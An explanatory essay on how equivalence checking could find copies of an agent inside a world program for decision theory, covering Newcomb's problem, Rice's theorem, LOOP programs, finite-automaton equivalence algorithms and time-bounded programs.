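# How far equivalence checking can locate copies of an agent inside a program

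## Why look for copies of an agent inside a program?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions, given what it believes and wants. To rank its options, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took each of them, including the ones it will not take. Statements of this kind are called action counterfactuals, and the schools of decision theory disagree about how to work them out. Causal decision theory changes the agent's action and its effects, and holds everything else fixed. In a newer family of theories, the agent chooses as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation (Yudkowsky, 2009, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*). That computation may run in several places at once, such as the agent's own hardware, a duplicate of the agent, or the machine of somebody trying to predict it, and these theories ask what would happen if its output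 were different in all of them.

The phrase "all copies of the agent" is hard to make exact. If someone writes the whole situation as a computer program, the phrase has a fairly definite meaning. It refers to every part of the program that computes the same thing as the agent. Equivalence checking, the branch of computer science that studies whether two programs or circuits behave alike, has tools for questions of this sort.

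### Newcomb's problem in four lines

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box holding $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a highly reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to take both. The agent knows all this when choosing.

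Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote the problem as a short program. In ordinary Python it comes out like this:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here `agent()` is the agent's code, which returns 1 for taking the closed box alone and 2 for taking both. The call in the third line is the prediction, since a perfect predictor runs the agent, and the call in the last line is the choice. `world()` needs no input and returns the agent's winnings. It is a world program, which is a program that computes the outcome of a situation containing the agent, or the utility of that outcome.

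Slepnev's agent can read the source code of both programs, and neither program is random. Action counterfactuals are a problem here because a deterministic program without inputs can return only one value. If `agent()` in fact returns 1, supposing that it returns 2 is a contradiction, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, an example from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so supposing that `agent()` returns 2 can't help the agent choose an action.

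One way around the problem is to edit the program. If both calls to `agent()` are replaced with 1, the program returns 1,000,000, and if they are replaced with 2, it returns 1,000. No contradiction arises, because each edited program is a different program from the original and does return that number. A commenter on Slepnev's post asked what his own method, a search for proofs about `world()`, added to this. "Admittedly, not much," Slepnev answered, except that his agent would notice if `world()` called another program that provably returns the same value as `agent()`.

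### A predictor that does not resemble the agent

That exception is where the difficulty starts. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changed one call:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor now runs `agent2()`, which returns the same output as `agent()` but need not otherwise resemble it. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had described the general case a year earlier. Suppose the agent runs an algorithm S, and some program never calls S but calls S', which gives the same output as S on every input. Then choosing an output for S must also affect how that program runs.

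Suppose the agent evaluates its options in `world2()` by replacing only the call that bears its name. `agent2()` still runs and returns its own output. The table shows the edited program's output in each case, and the last column shows the output when both calls are replaced.

| Action written in | Only `agent()` replaced, `agent2()` returns 1 | Only `agent()` replaced, `agent2()` returns 2 | Both replaced |
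|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closed box only) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 (both boxes) | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If only one call is replaced, taking both boxes looks better by exactly 1,000 whatever the prediction was, but if both are replaced, taking only the closed box looks better by 999,000. An agent that relies on replacing just one call takes both boxes, so `agent2()` returns 2 and the agent collects 1,000. The outputs 1,001,000 and 0 could never come from `world2()` itself, since each requires the two programs to disagree.

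Not everyone would call the partial replacement a mistake. It reproduces the causal decision theorist's argument that the agent should treat the prediction as fixed because it lies in the past. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends taking both boxes on the ground that it guarantees 1,000 more, while granting that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million. The same disagreement arises when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. If the agent holds fixed the probability p that its opponent cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. If both programs move together, cooperating is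 worth 2 and defecting 1. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists accept defection as the rational choice.

Anyone who accepts the partial replacement as a counterfactual has no need to look for copies. The search matters to people who agree with Soares and Fallenstein that the counterfactual for an action must have every instance of the agent's decision process select that action. For them, the partial replacement describes an impossible world, and the agent needs some way of knowing that `agent2()` is one of those instances.

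### The recipe, and its first step

Two definitions make the procedure general. The agent function is the mapping from observations to actions that the agent's code computes. A copy is any part of the world program that computes the agent function, whatever its code looks like. The recipe is then:

1. Find every copy of the agent in the world program.
2. Substitute the action under consideration for each copy.
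3. Run the edited program and record the output.

That output is the replacement counterfactual for the action. The agent repeats the procedure for each action and takes the action with the highest result. If the agent receives observations before acting, it substitutes a policy (a complete mapping from observations to actions) instead of a single action.

Finding the copies is the subject here. Substituting and running look clerical by comparison, and mostly they are, although a replacement can come out wrong or undefined even when the agent has located every copy. (Slepnev's agent gives a hint of why. It receives no observations, so its agent function is a single number, and any unrelated program that happens to return that number would count as a copy.)

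The visible call to `agent()` isn't essential either. Nesov remarks in the comments on his post that he could have used a third program, `agent3()`, for the agent's own move. The world program would then not mention the agent at all. A search that matched names or source text would find nothing to replace, so the program would return the same number for every action, and the agent would conclude that its choice didn't affect its winnings.

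*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) shows most clearly how much depends on the first step. The post compares causal decision theory (CDT) with ambient and updateless decision theory (ADT and UDT), two members of the newer family. It builds an agent from a Simulator, which runs pieces of code for a limited number of steps, a Correlator, which is an equivalence checker that looks for proofs of limited length that two pieces of code return equal results, and an Executive, which divides the work between them and picks the action. The agent cannot learn that a predictor will match it just by running the code, because an agent that simulates itself has to simulate its own simulation, and so on without end. In this toy design, an agent without the Correlator follows CDT, treating the predictor's output as an unknown unrelated to its own and taking both boxes. Adding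 the Correlator turns it into an ADT/UDT agent, which takes one box.

According to the discussion under the post, even the agent without a Correlator takes one box if the predictor calls the same function as the agent, as in Slepnev's original `world()`, because it detects that it directly influences both calls. The agent goes wrong only when the second program has a different name.

### Should the strategy be an argument of the world program?

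Some participants in these discussions thought the difficulty was avoidable, because whoever poses the problem could write the world program as a function of the agent's strategy. The program would call the strategy wherever the agent acts or somebody predicts the agent, pass in the information available at that point, and contain no other reference to the agent's choices. One could then plug in each strategy and compare the outputs, without searching for copies of the agent. This format also exposes incompletely specified problems and excludes contrived ones, such as a world that pays a dollar if and only if the agent's source code, read as a number, is prime.

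Nesov replies with a third version of the program, `world3(action)`. Its last line uses the parameter `action`, which receives the agent's choice, while the line that fills the closed box still calls `agent2()`. The problem is the same as before, but the notation can lead the agent to treat the parameter as the only place where its decision enters, when the prediction matters just as much. Nesov therefore thinks an explicit dependence can do harm even when the problem statement supplies it. He would pass `agent()` in as the argument, ignore where the call was separated from the rest of the program, and leave the agent to reconstruct every dependence from the definitions of the two programs.

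The explicit format seems right for textbook exercises, and tidier, because whoever writes the exercise knows where the predictor runs the agent and can put the strategy there. But it works only if the world program contains no *other* reference to the agent's choices, and checking that means looking for copies. Suppose the program simulates a planet, and somewhere in the simulation a simulated processor runs an interpreter, which runs the agent's code with every variable renamed. Nobody could rule out such a copy by reading the source. Searching for copies seems right when the world program wasn't written with the agent's place in it marked, because the agent then has to find the copies itself.

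### The question Soares and Fallenstein asked

Soares and Fallenstein raise a version of this worry in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015). They consider a form of updateless decision theory that represents the world as a graph, with a node for the agent's algorithm and arrows from that node to every action the algorithm determines. Drawing such a graph requires a way to separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out. They ask how the theory is supposed to detect that the agent and its opponent implement the same algorithm, and whether this would still work if the opponent's algorithm were written in a foreign programming language or otherwise obfuscated.

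They left the question open and added that even finding all the perfect copies might not be enough, since an opponent could do what the agent does only 80 per cent of the time. They also pointed out that an agent that searches for proofs about the outcome of the whole world program never has to locate itself explicitly.

Yudkowsky and Soares define their functional decision theory using "subjunctive dependence", in which two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function. Two calculators working on the same sum are related in this way, even if they sit on opposite sides of the universe and share no history. Sharing a feature by coincidence does not create this dependence, so if both calculators happened to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo. The theory needs a graph of these dependencies as an input, and they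 call working out the structure of these dependencies from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the field. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise concludes that the theory would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

Equivalence checking might provide the test Soares and Fallenstein asked about, which would compare two programs by the functions they compute rather than by their text. It does not explain what it means for one logical fact to affect another, which is a broader problem.

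### What a test of sameness can promise

Such a test checks for extensional equivalence. Two programs are extensionally equivalent if, on every input, they give the same result or both fail to halt. A program that returns x + y is equivalent to one that returns y + x, and a fast sorting program is equivalent to a slow one if both sort correctly. A program that returns 0 for every whole number is not equivalent to one that returns 0 for positive numbers and loops forever on the rest.

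A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer. For example, equivalence is decidable for two programs that always halt and take a single byte as input, because a checker can run both on all 256 possible inputs and compare the outputs.

A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts with yes on every true case but may run forever on false ones. Whether the two programs differ is such a question if they accept any whole number instead of a byte, because a checker can try 0, then 1, then 2, and stop at the first disagreement. If the programs are equivalent, the checker never stops. Someone looking for copies needs to confirm equivalence, which this method can never do, although it eventually rules out every program that isn't a copy.

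A checker is sound but incomplete if its "equivalent" verdicts are always right but it misses some equivalent pairs. The Correlator is of this kind because a proof that two programs agree guarantees that they do, but programs can also agree when no short proof exists. One participant in the discussion of that design gave an example. Suppose f() and g() are computations too long for the agent to run. A checker that can only run code and compare source text cannot establish that f() + g() equals g() + f(), but one that can also apply the commutativity of addition can do so immediately.

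*Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I* (2012), which imagines a tournament between programs that can read each other's code, ranks the alternatives for any such component. The best is a well-written module, which returns a correct answer or "Unknown". A sloppy one can get stuck in an endless process, and a bad one is sometimes wrong. Engineers would generally agree with this preference. But a checker that always answers "Unknown" is never wrong either, and in Newcomb's problem missing a copy loses more money than a false match. An agent that fails to recognise `agent2()` takes both boxes and ends up 999,000 short. If an unrelated program that always returns 2 determines what is in the closed box, and a faulty checker declares it a copy, the agent takes only the closed box, finds it empty, and loses 1,000. Other payoffs could make false matches the worse error, but a low rate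 of them is not enough by itself to make a checker good enough for this use. It also has to find most of the copies, and Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always halts with the right verdict on arbitrary programs.

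## What does Rice's theorem rule out, and what does it leave open?

Whether a program is a copy of the agent depends only on what the program computes. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on the function a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can accept an arbitrary program, always halt, and correctly report whether the program has such a property. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result for sets of numbers that a program can list: "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". A class is trivial if it contains every such set or none of them, and "completely recursive" roughly means decidable.

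Computing the agent function is a property of this kind. The agent's own code has it, and a program that loops forever on every input lacks it as long as the agent halts on at least one observation. So there is no general test for copies.

### The proof for an agent

The proof relies on the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no algorithm can decide, for every machine M and input x, whether M halts on x. If some function `halts(m, x)` always gave the right answer, one could write a program that takes the code m of a machine, calls `halts(m, m)`, loops forever if the result is yes, and halts if it is no. Given its own code as input, that program would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction.

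Now take any M and x, and write a new program around the agent:

```
def P(observation):
    run(M, x)
    return agent(observation)
```

P ignores whatever M returns. If M halts on x, P reaches the second line and gives the agent's action on every observation, so it is a copy. If M never halts on x, P never reaches the second line and gives no action on any observation. So P is a copy of the agent exactly when M halts on x. Anyone with a test for copies could write P for any M and x, apply the test to the text of P without running it, and learn whether M halts on x. Nobody can do that for every M and x, so no such test exists.

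The argument doesn't depend on any special property of the agent. It works for the agent in Newcomb's problem, which receives no observations, because in that case P runs M and then returns the agent's one action.

Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for near-copies, such as Soares and Fallenstein's 80-per-cent opponent. Matching the agent on at least 80 out of 100 listed observations is still a property of the function a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't.

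### Confirming a match and ruling one out

A question without a general test may still be semi-decidable. Suppose the agent halts on every observation and there are only finitely many observations. A checker can run the candidate on each one. If every run halts with the agent's action, the checker has confirmed in finite time that the candidate is a copy. If any run halts with a different action, the candidate is not a copy. But if a run hasn't halted yet, no general method can determine whether it ever will. The checker can therefore eventually confirm every copy, but it cannot rule out every candidate that isn't one.

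In Newcomb's problem a single run of the predictor is enough for somebody outside the situation, though not for the agent itself.

If the agent answers infinitely many possible observations, running the candidate on all of them takes forever, and no cleverer procedure can confirm every true match. The reason comes from a pair of very simple programs:

```
def zero(n):
    return 0

def Q(n):
    return 1 if halts_within(M, x, n) else 0
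```

Here `halts_within` runs M on x for at most n steps and reports whether it has stopped. If M never halts, Q returns 0 for every n and is equivalent to `zero`. If M halts at step 5,000, Q returns 0 up to n = 4,999 and 1 from then on. So Q and `zero` are equivalent exactly when M never halts. A procedure that confirmed every true equivalence would therefore confirm that M never halts whenever that is the case. Running M alongside that procedure would then solve the halting problem.

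The same construction works for any agent that always halts and has at least two possible actions. Q(n) gives the agent's action on observation n until M has halted, and some other action afterwards.

This also limits proof search. If the Correlator from the toy design described earlier had no limit on proof length, it would find every match that its axioms can prove. But if the axioms prove only true equalities, and the agent answers infinitely many observations, some copies cannot be proved from the axioms.

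### Guaranteed halting does not help by itself

Equivalence remains undecidable even among programs that are certain to halt. The proof with P relies on a possible infinite loop hidden in the candidate, but the proof with Q does not. Both `zero` and Q halt on every input, yet no algorithm decides, for every M and x, whether they are equivalent.

An example from number theory makes this less surprising. Suppose a program takes a natural number n and returns 0 if 2n + 4 is the sum of two primes, and 1 otherwise. It always halts, since it only has to try the primes below 2n + 4. It is equivalent to `zero` exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A general equivalence test for programs that always halt would settle this conjecture and many others.

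Guaranteed halting does make the problem easier in one respect, because a checker can then discover every mismatch by trying inputs one at a time. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, a preprint, measures the difference. He compares arbitrary programs with programs for the primitive recursive functions, a large class of functions that are defined on every input. For an agent that always halts, his results come to this:

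| Question about a candidate | Candidate may run forever | Candidate is primitive recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match the agent on one given observation? | Only a match is semi-decidable (Σ1-complete) | Decidable |
| Does it match on every one of infinitely many observations? | Neither a match nor a mismatch is semi-decidable (Π2-complete) | Only a mismatch is semi-decidable (Π1-complete) |

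The labels come from the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable questions by the pattern of "for every" and "there is" needed to state them. An arbitrary candidate is a copy if *for every* observation *there is* a number of steps within which it halts with the agent's action. That pattern is Π2, and "complete" means that the question is as hard as any other at its level. If the candidate always halts, the "there is" is unnecessary and the question is Π1.

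The bottom left cell describes the hardest case. Even someone who could look up the answer to every halting question could only confirm mismatches there. It is this hard because, if we change P to run M on the observation instead of on a fixed x, P is a copy of the agent exactly when M halts on *every* input.

Matos also points out that Rice's theorem is false for primitive recursive functions. Returning 0 on input 0 is a property of the function computed that some of these functions have and others don't, and running the program once decides it. Proving that equivalence is undecidable among programs that always halt therefore requires an argument other than Rice's theorem, such as the one with Q, and each restriction on a language has to be examined separately.

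### LOOP programs, and the effect of one nested loop

The best-known place to do so is a tiny programming language that Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, used to study running times. A LOOP program works on registers, each of which holds a whole number of any size, and it has only five kinds of instruction. `X = Y` copies a register, `X = X + 1` adds one, `X = 0` clears, and `LOOP X` and `END` mark the start and finish of a block that the machine repeats X times. The machine reads the number of repetitions when it enters the loop, so this program doubles X and then stops:

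```
LOOP X
    X = X + 1
END
```

No instruction inside the block can change the number of repetitions, so every LOOP program halts. The language can still compute multiplication, exponentiation and the xth prime number, and Meyer and Ritchie show that it computes exactly the primitive recursive functions.

LOOP programs are classified by how deeply their loops are nested. L1 programs may have many loops, one after another, but none inside another. L2 allows one level of nesting. In *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, Tsichritzis (1970) gave an algorithm that decides equivalence for L1 and showed that none exists for L2.

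One level of nesting is enough to write Q. An outer loop that runs n times can simulate n steps of a machine, with each pass carrying out one step and using short inner loops to test the registers. Without nesting, programs can add, divide by a fixed number, take the remainder and test for zero, but they cannot multiply one input by another.

Beck (1975) located the boundary more exactly in *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz*. If L1 gains an instruction that subtracts one, equivalence stays decidable, because every program still translates into Presburger arithmetic, a decidable theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. If L1 also gains an instruction that adds two registers, equivalence becomes undecidable, even without nested loops. A loop can then multiply X by Y by adding Y to a total X times, which lets a program evaluate polynomials.

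Polynomials alone are harmless, since two of them are equal everywhere exactly if their coefficients match. The damage comes from combining them with a test for equality. Let a program return 0 if two polynomials p and q have the same value on its inputs, and 1 otherwise. It is equivalent to the constant 1 exactly if the equation p = q has no solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every such equation. The functions in Beck's argument grow no faster than polynomials do, so a limit on how fast outputs grow does not restore decidability. (Limits on running time are a separate matter.)

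L1 seems too weak to model most agents of interest. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, classify testing equivalence of L1 programs as NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with program length.

Beck describes a language in which equivalence is trivial to check, although the language can express every primitive recursive function. An algorithm can go through all the ordinary definitions of these functions and list only the shortest one for each function. It adds a definition to the list once it has found, for each shorter definition, an input on which the two differ. The search always finds such an input if the functions differ. A program in Beck's language is a position in this list, so each function has exactly one program, and two programs are equivalent only if they are the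 same number.

Beck calls such languages somewhat pathological. They don't help in finding copies, because an algorithm that translated ordinary LOOP programs into this one would decide their equivalence, which is undecidable. The example shows that whether equivalence is decidable depends on the language the programs are written in, not only on the class of functions they compute. An agent that must read a world program written by someone else can't choose that language.

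### What the theorem leaves open

Meyer and Ritchie warn at the start of their paper against drawing practical conclusions too quickly from undecidability results. No algorithm can find every possible improvement to a program, but compilers in the 1960s already removed obvious waste, such as two "clear and add" instructions in a row, from many programs.

People have made this mistake about agents too. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code* objects to arguments in which one agent learns how another decides by reading its source code. According to the post, Rice's theorem prevents this even if the two agents are clones, since an agent can't reliably work out which decision theory it uses. Replies pointed out that the theorem concerns a single method for all programs, and that people prove things about particular programs all the time.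 For example, a program consisting only of `return 0` halts. The replies added that in languages such as Idris and Coq, every program that passes the type checker halts.

The replies seem right, and clones are an even easier case. Two deterministic programs with the same text compute the same function, and comparing texts is trivial, so an agent can know that its clone will match it without knowing what either will do.

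A sound but incomplete checker is therefore possible, and comparing texts is the simplest example. But Rice's theorem implies that any such checker that always halts misses infinitely many copies of the agent. If it missed only finitely many, adding a list of those copies to the checker would produce the general test that the theorem rules out.

How much a checker's missed copies matter depends on where the candidate programs come from. Programmers seldom write a function whose behaviour depends on whether some unrelated machine halts, so a checker could miss infinitely many copies and still recognise most of those that occur in practice. But an opponent who wants to escape recognition can choose a program that the checker misses. Soares and Fallenstein asked about obfuscated opponents of this kind, and a checker's average success rate on ordinary code is poor evidence of how well it would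 recognise them.

Another way to avoid Rice's theorem is to check for something stricter than extensional equivalence. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2017) orders equivalence relations by how fine they are. An equivalence relation sorts all programs into groups, and one relation is finer than another if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's. The relation at the bottom puts every program in its own group, the one at the top puts all programs in a single group, and extensional equivalence is in between. Rice's theorem applies to extensional equivalence and every coarser relation, and of these only the one at the top is decidable.

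The theorem doesn't cover finer relations, and some of them are decidable, such as having the same text up to variable names or having the same normal form in a suitable language. *Elementary Recursive Algorithms* discusses the decidability of a more ambitious relation, which holds when two recursive programs express the same algorithm.

A finer relation can still be undecidable. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) describe work by Andrea Asperti that extends Rice's theorem to groups of programs that compute the same function *and* have similar running-time growth. *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2019) proves a general version that also applies to time and memory use. So requiring a copy to be about as fast as the agent would not make the test decidable.

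Combining decidable tests can also produce an undecidable one. If one decidable relation links program A to program B, and another links B to C, a checker could treat A and C as equivalent and keep chaining links in this way. But deciding whether any such chain connects two items can be impossible, as Moyen and Simonsen show with two relations that are each decidable with very little memory. The items are snapshots of a machine's computation, each with a step number. The first relation links a snapshot to the next one if the step number is even, and the second does so if it is odd. A chain that alternates between the relations follows the whole computation, so deciding whether it reaches the end amounts to solving the halting problem. A search that combines two reliable checkers may therefore never finish unless the designer limits the length of the chains.

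### Testing a candidate and listing the candidates

So far, the candidate copy has always been identified in advance. In `world2()` from Newcomb's problem, it is `agent2()`, a function with its own name. An agent that faces an unfamiliar world program must list the parts that might be copies and test each one. Rice's theorem is about the testing. The listing can fail for a different reason, which is that nobody has defined what counts as a part of a program.

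If only named functions count as candidates, the list is short, but it leaves out a predictor whose code someone has pasted into a larger function. Counting every unbroken run of lines would include that predictor, and a program of 100 lines has only 5,050 such runs. But if the predictor's lines alternate with lines that do something else, only a selection of separate lines will match, and there are about 10^30 ways to select lines from 100. None of these definitions includes a copy that exists only as data, such as code that the world program passes to an interpreter.

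A part also needs an input and an output, so its definition must specify which variables hold the observation and which hold the action. It must also specify which differences in encoding are allowed. A program that writes 0 and 1 where the agent writes 1 and 2 should presumably still count as computing the same function. But if the definition allows any translation, a part that merely passes on the observation also counts as a copy, because the translation can compute the agent's action from it.

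The nearest thing to a definition may be a normal form in Matos's preprint. He considers a system S that contains a function f in exactly one place and has no feedback, and shows that it always reduces to

S(f, x) = h(x, f(g(x)))

Here g prepares the input for f, and h computes the final result from f's answer and the original input x. Replacement requires this form because one can then swap f for another function without changing g or h. In `world2()`, f could be `agent2()`, and h would be everything else, including the agent's own choice. The world program has no input, so x and g are not needed.

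But the formula alone doesn't pick out the parts of a program, because if h ignores f's answer, any function fits into any program. Matos suggests that f is an important part of S if no algorithm can decide, given f, whether S ever returns 0. This excludes functions that h ignores, but also some that matter. If f always halts, a world program without inputs returns a single number, and one run shows whether it is 0. So the predictor in Newcomb's problem doesn't count as an important part, although $1,000,000 depends on it. The agent needs to know how much f contributes to the outcome, but the criterion measures f's contribution to undecidability.

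Listing a program's parts can sometimes make a hard test unnecessary. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs P, the program from the proof above, which runs M and then calls the agent. No general method can decide whether P as a whole is a copy, but a search inside P can find the call to `agent()` in its last line and replace that instead. If M halts, the prediction follows the substituted action. If M never halts, the world program never finishes, whatever action the agent considers. The edited program behaves correctly in both cases, so there is no need to decide whether M halts. This works only because the agent's code appears in P in a recognisable form. If P ended with a call to an obfuscated copy, the search would have to recognise that copy first.

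## When can finite-state and time-bounded copies be recognised, and at what cost?

Exact tests for copies exist if the agent and the candidate are simple enough. The most familiar case is the finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed list of states. Each state has an action, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and observation. If there are only two actions, textbooks call this a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) and label each state "accepting" or "non-accepting" according to its action.

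A finite-state agent can play a game of any length, so there are infinitely many sequences of observations it might receive. A checker can't try them all, but it can compare states instead, because there are only finitely many.

### Merging states by hand

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates in the first round and then does whatever the opponent did last. A machine with two states, A and B, can play it, and so can a more wasteful machine with states 1, 2 and 3:

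| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | cooperate | A | B |
| B | defect | A | B |
| 1 (start) | cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | defect | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | cooperate | 1 | 2 |

John Hopcroft and Richard Karp published a fast way to compare such machines in 1971. Put every state in a group of its own, and start a list of pairs of states that have to match. The first entry is the pair of start states. Then take pairs off the list one at a time:

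1. If the two states are already in the same group, drop the pair.
2. If their actions differ, stop. The machines are not equivalent.
3. Otherwise, merge their groups and add the pair of next states for each observation to the list.

If the list runs out, the machines are equivalent. For the two versions of tit-for-tat, the method merges three times:

| Pair | Actions | Groups after merging | Pairs added |
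|---|---|---|---|
| A and 1 | both cooperate | {A, 1} {B} {2} {3} | (A, 3), (B, 2) |
| A and 3 | both cooperate | {A, 1, 3} {B} {2} | (A, 1), (B, 2) |
| B and 2 | both defect | {A, 1, 3} {B, 2} | (A, 1), (B, 2) |

The four pairs still on the list are already in the same groups, so the method drops them and reports that the machines are equivalent.

If state 3 led to state 1 after a defection, the second row would add the pair (B, 1) instead of (B, 2). The method would stop there because B defects and 1 cooperates. This mismatch appears when the opponent cooperates once and then defects, since tit-for-tat defects next but the altered machine cooperates.

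Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so two machines with n and m states allow at most n + m − 1 merges. Two machines with 1,000 states each need at most 1,999 merges, whereas a method that recorded every pair separately might have to go through a million pairs. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (Almeida, Moreira and Reis, 2009) gives a running time roughly proportional to k(n + m), where k is the number of possible observations. The original algorithm compared actions only at the end. Almeida, Moreira and Reis changed it to stop at the first clash, as in step 2, and they expect this to save a lot of work because two random DFAs are very rarely equivalent. The change should also help a search for copies, since most candidates will fail early.

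An agent with many candidates to test could also shrink each machine to its smallest equivalent DFA, which takes time proportional to kn log n for a machine with n states and k input symbols. Equivalent machines shrink to the same DFA, apart from the names of the states. Shrinking the agent's machine and a candidate's together also shows which of their states are equivalent, so the agent can recognise a copy that starts partway through a game.

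### Nondeterministic machines and machines described by variables

Checking equivalence takes far more computation for nondeterministic finite automata (NFAs), which can have several possible next states for the same observation. An NFA accepts a sequence of observations if at least one path through its states ends in an accepting state. NFAs are an odd way to run an agent, but they can specify one very briefly. For example, an NFA with 11 states can specify an agent that defects exactly when the tenth most recent observation was a defection, because a new path can start counting at each defection. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has to keep track of the last ten observations, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states.

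Almeida and colleagues extend the merging method to NFAs by comparing sets of states, generating each set only when a comparison needs it. But an NFA with n states has 2^n sets of states, and NFA equivalence is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input. Every known algorithm for these problems can take exponential time.

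Filippo Bonchi and Damien Pous devised a shortcut that skips any pair of sets whose match follows from earlier matches. For example, if X matches Y and V matches W, then the union of X and V must match the union of Y and W. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) uses the shortcut to prove that the patterns (a + b)\* and (a\*b)\*a\* describe the same sequences, where + means "or" and \* means "any number of times". The saving can be exponential, according to *Sound up-to techniques and Complete abstract domains* (2018), and *Abstraction, Up-to Techniques and Games for Systems of Fixpoint Equations* (2020) reports that the algorithm performs very well in practice. Checking equivalence is still PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

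Programs seldom list their states. The ten-observation agent would normally have ten Boolean variables and a rule that shifts their values along by one place each round. With 100 variables the rule is hardly longer, but the machine has about 10^30 states, so a method that is linear in the number of states is impractical. A checker can use little memory by storing only the current values of both machines' variables, but it may have to follow exponentially many steps. This problem is PSPACE-complete too, even though both machines are deterministic. Compact descriptions make problems harder throughout complexity theory, and *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) calls the exponential increase in difficulty a well-known phenomenon.

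Graphics processors can raise the limit somewhat. In *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*, Heemstra, Martens and Wijs (2025) replace the merging, which is hard to do in parallel, with a large shared table of state pairs. Their tool, GPUexplore, handles hundreds of millions to billions of states well on other problems, and they expect equivalence checking to scale similarly. Thirty Boolean variables give about a billion states. They tested equivalence checking on artificial machines, each compared with itself, because there are no public collections of DFAs with millions of states.

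*Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014) presents algorithms that store transitions as binary decision diagrams (compact graphs that represent Boolean functions) and merge parts of those graphs as well as states. This can help a lot if the transitions are regular.

Every real computer has finite memory, so it is a finite-state machine, and equivalence is decidable for any program that runs on it. But a program with one kilobyte of memory can have up to 2^8192 states, so decidability is almost no evidence that anyone could carry out the test.

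### What a time limit does and doesn't achieve

Whether Rice's theorem still matters for agents with a limited running time depends on the kind of limit.

If both programs halt within a fixed number of steps, say a million, and there are finitely many observations, a checker can run both programs on every observation and compare the results. Brossard (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, notes that limits on steps and on the number of states restore decidability by exhaustive enumeration. A fixed step limit can be enough even if observations may have any length. A program that reads one symbol per step can read at most a million symbols in a million steps, so the checker only has to test finitely many opening sequences.

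A limit that grows with the length of the observation doesn't have this effect. Consider:

```
def R(observation):
    if halts_within(M, x, len(observation)):
        return 1
    return 0
```

R is the earlier program Q with the observation's length in place of the number n, so a test for whether R always returns 0 would again solve the halting problem. But R runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most some fixed power of the observation's length. Equivalence is therefore undecidable even for polynomial-time programs. Q doesn't show this if n is written in digits, because a seven-digit input such as 1,000,000 makes Q simulate a million steps.

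Even when programs are limited to linear time, no algorithm can decide whether one is equivalent to a program that always rejects. University at Buffalo's *CSE491/596 Lecture Wed. 10/11/23* (2023) proves this with a two-tape machine that checks whether its input is a complete transcript of a Turing machine M accepting x. The machine copies the transcript and runs along both copies together, comparing each snapshot with the next, which takes three passes over the input in total. It accepts only if every step is legal and M ends up accepting. The machine therefore rejects every input exactly when M doesn't accept x, and no algorithm can decide whether M accepts x.

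*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) characterises what algorithms can still decide about programs in such classes, including the polynomial-time ones. One result is that having the source code helps surprisingly little. If a checker can confirm a property of the function from the code, the checker can also confirm that property by running the program on chosen inputs, as long as it knows an upper bound on the size of the smallest program for that function.

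Only finitely many programs have, say, at most 10,000 characters, and any two that aren't equivalent differ on some observation. A long enough list of test observations therefore separates every inequivalent pair. If the agent and a candidate are both within that size limit, agreement on the whole list proves that the candidate is a copy. But no algorithm can calculate how long the list must be for every size limit, because such an algorithm would make equivalence decidable.

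So a time limit has to come with a limit on how much of the observation the program can read. Most agents of practical interest have both limits, and for them the difficulty is how much computation the check takes.

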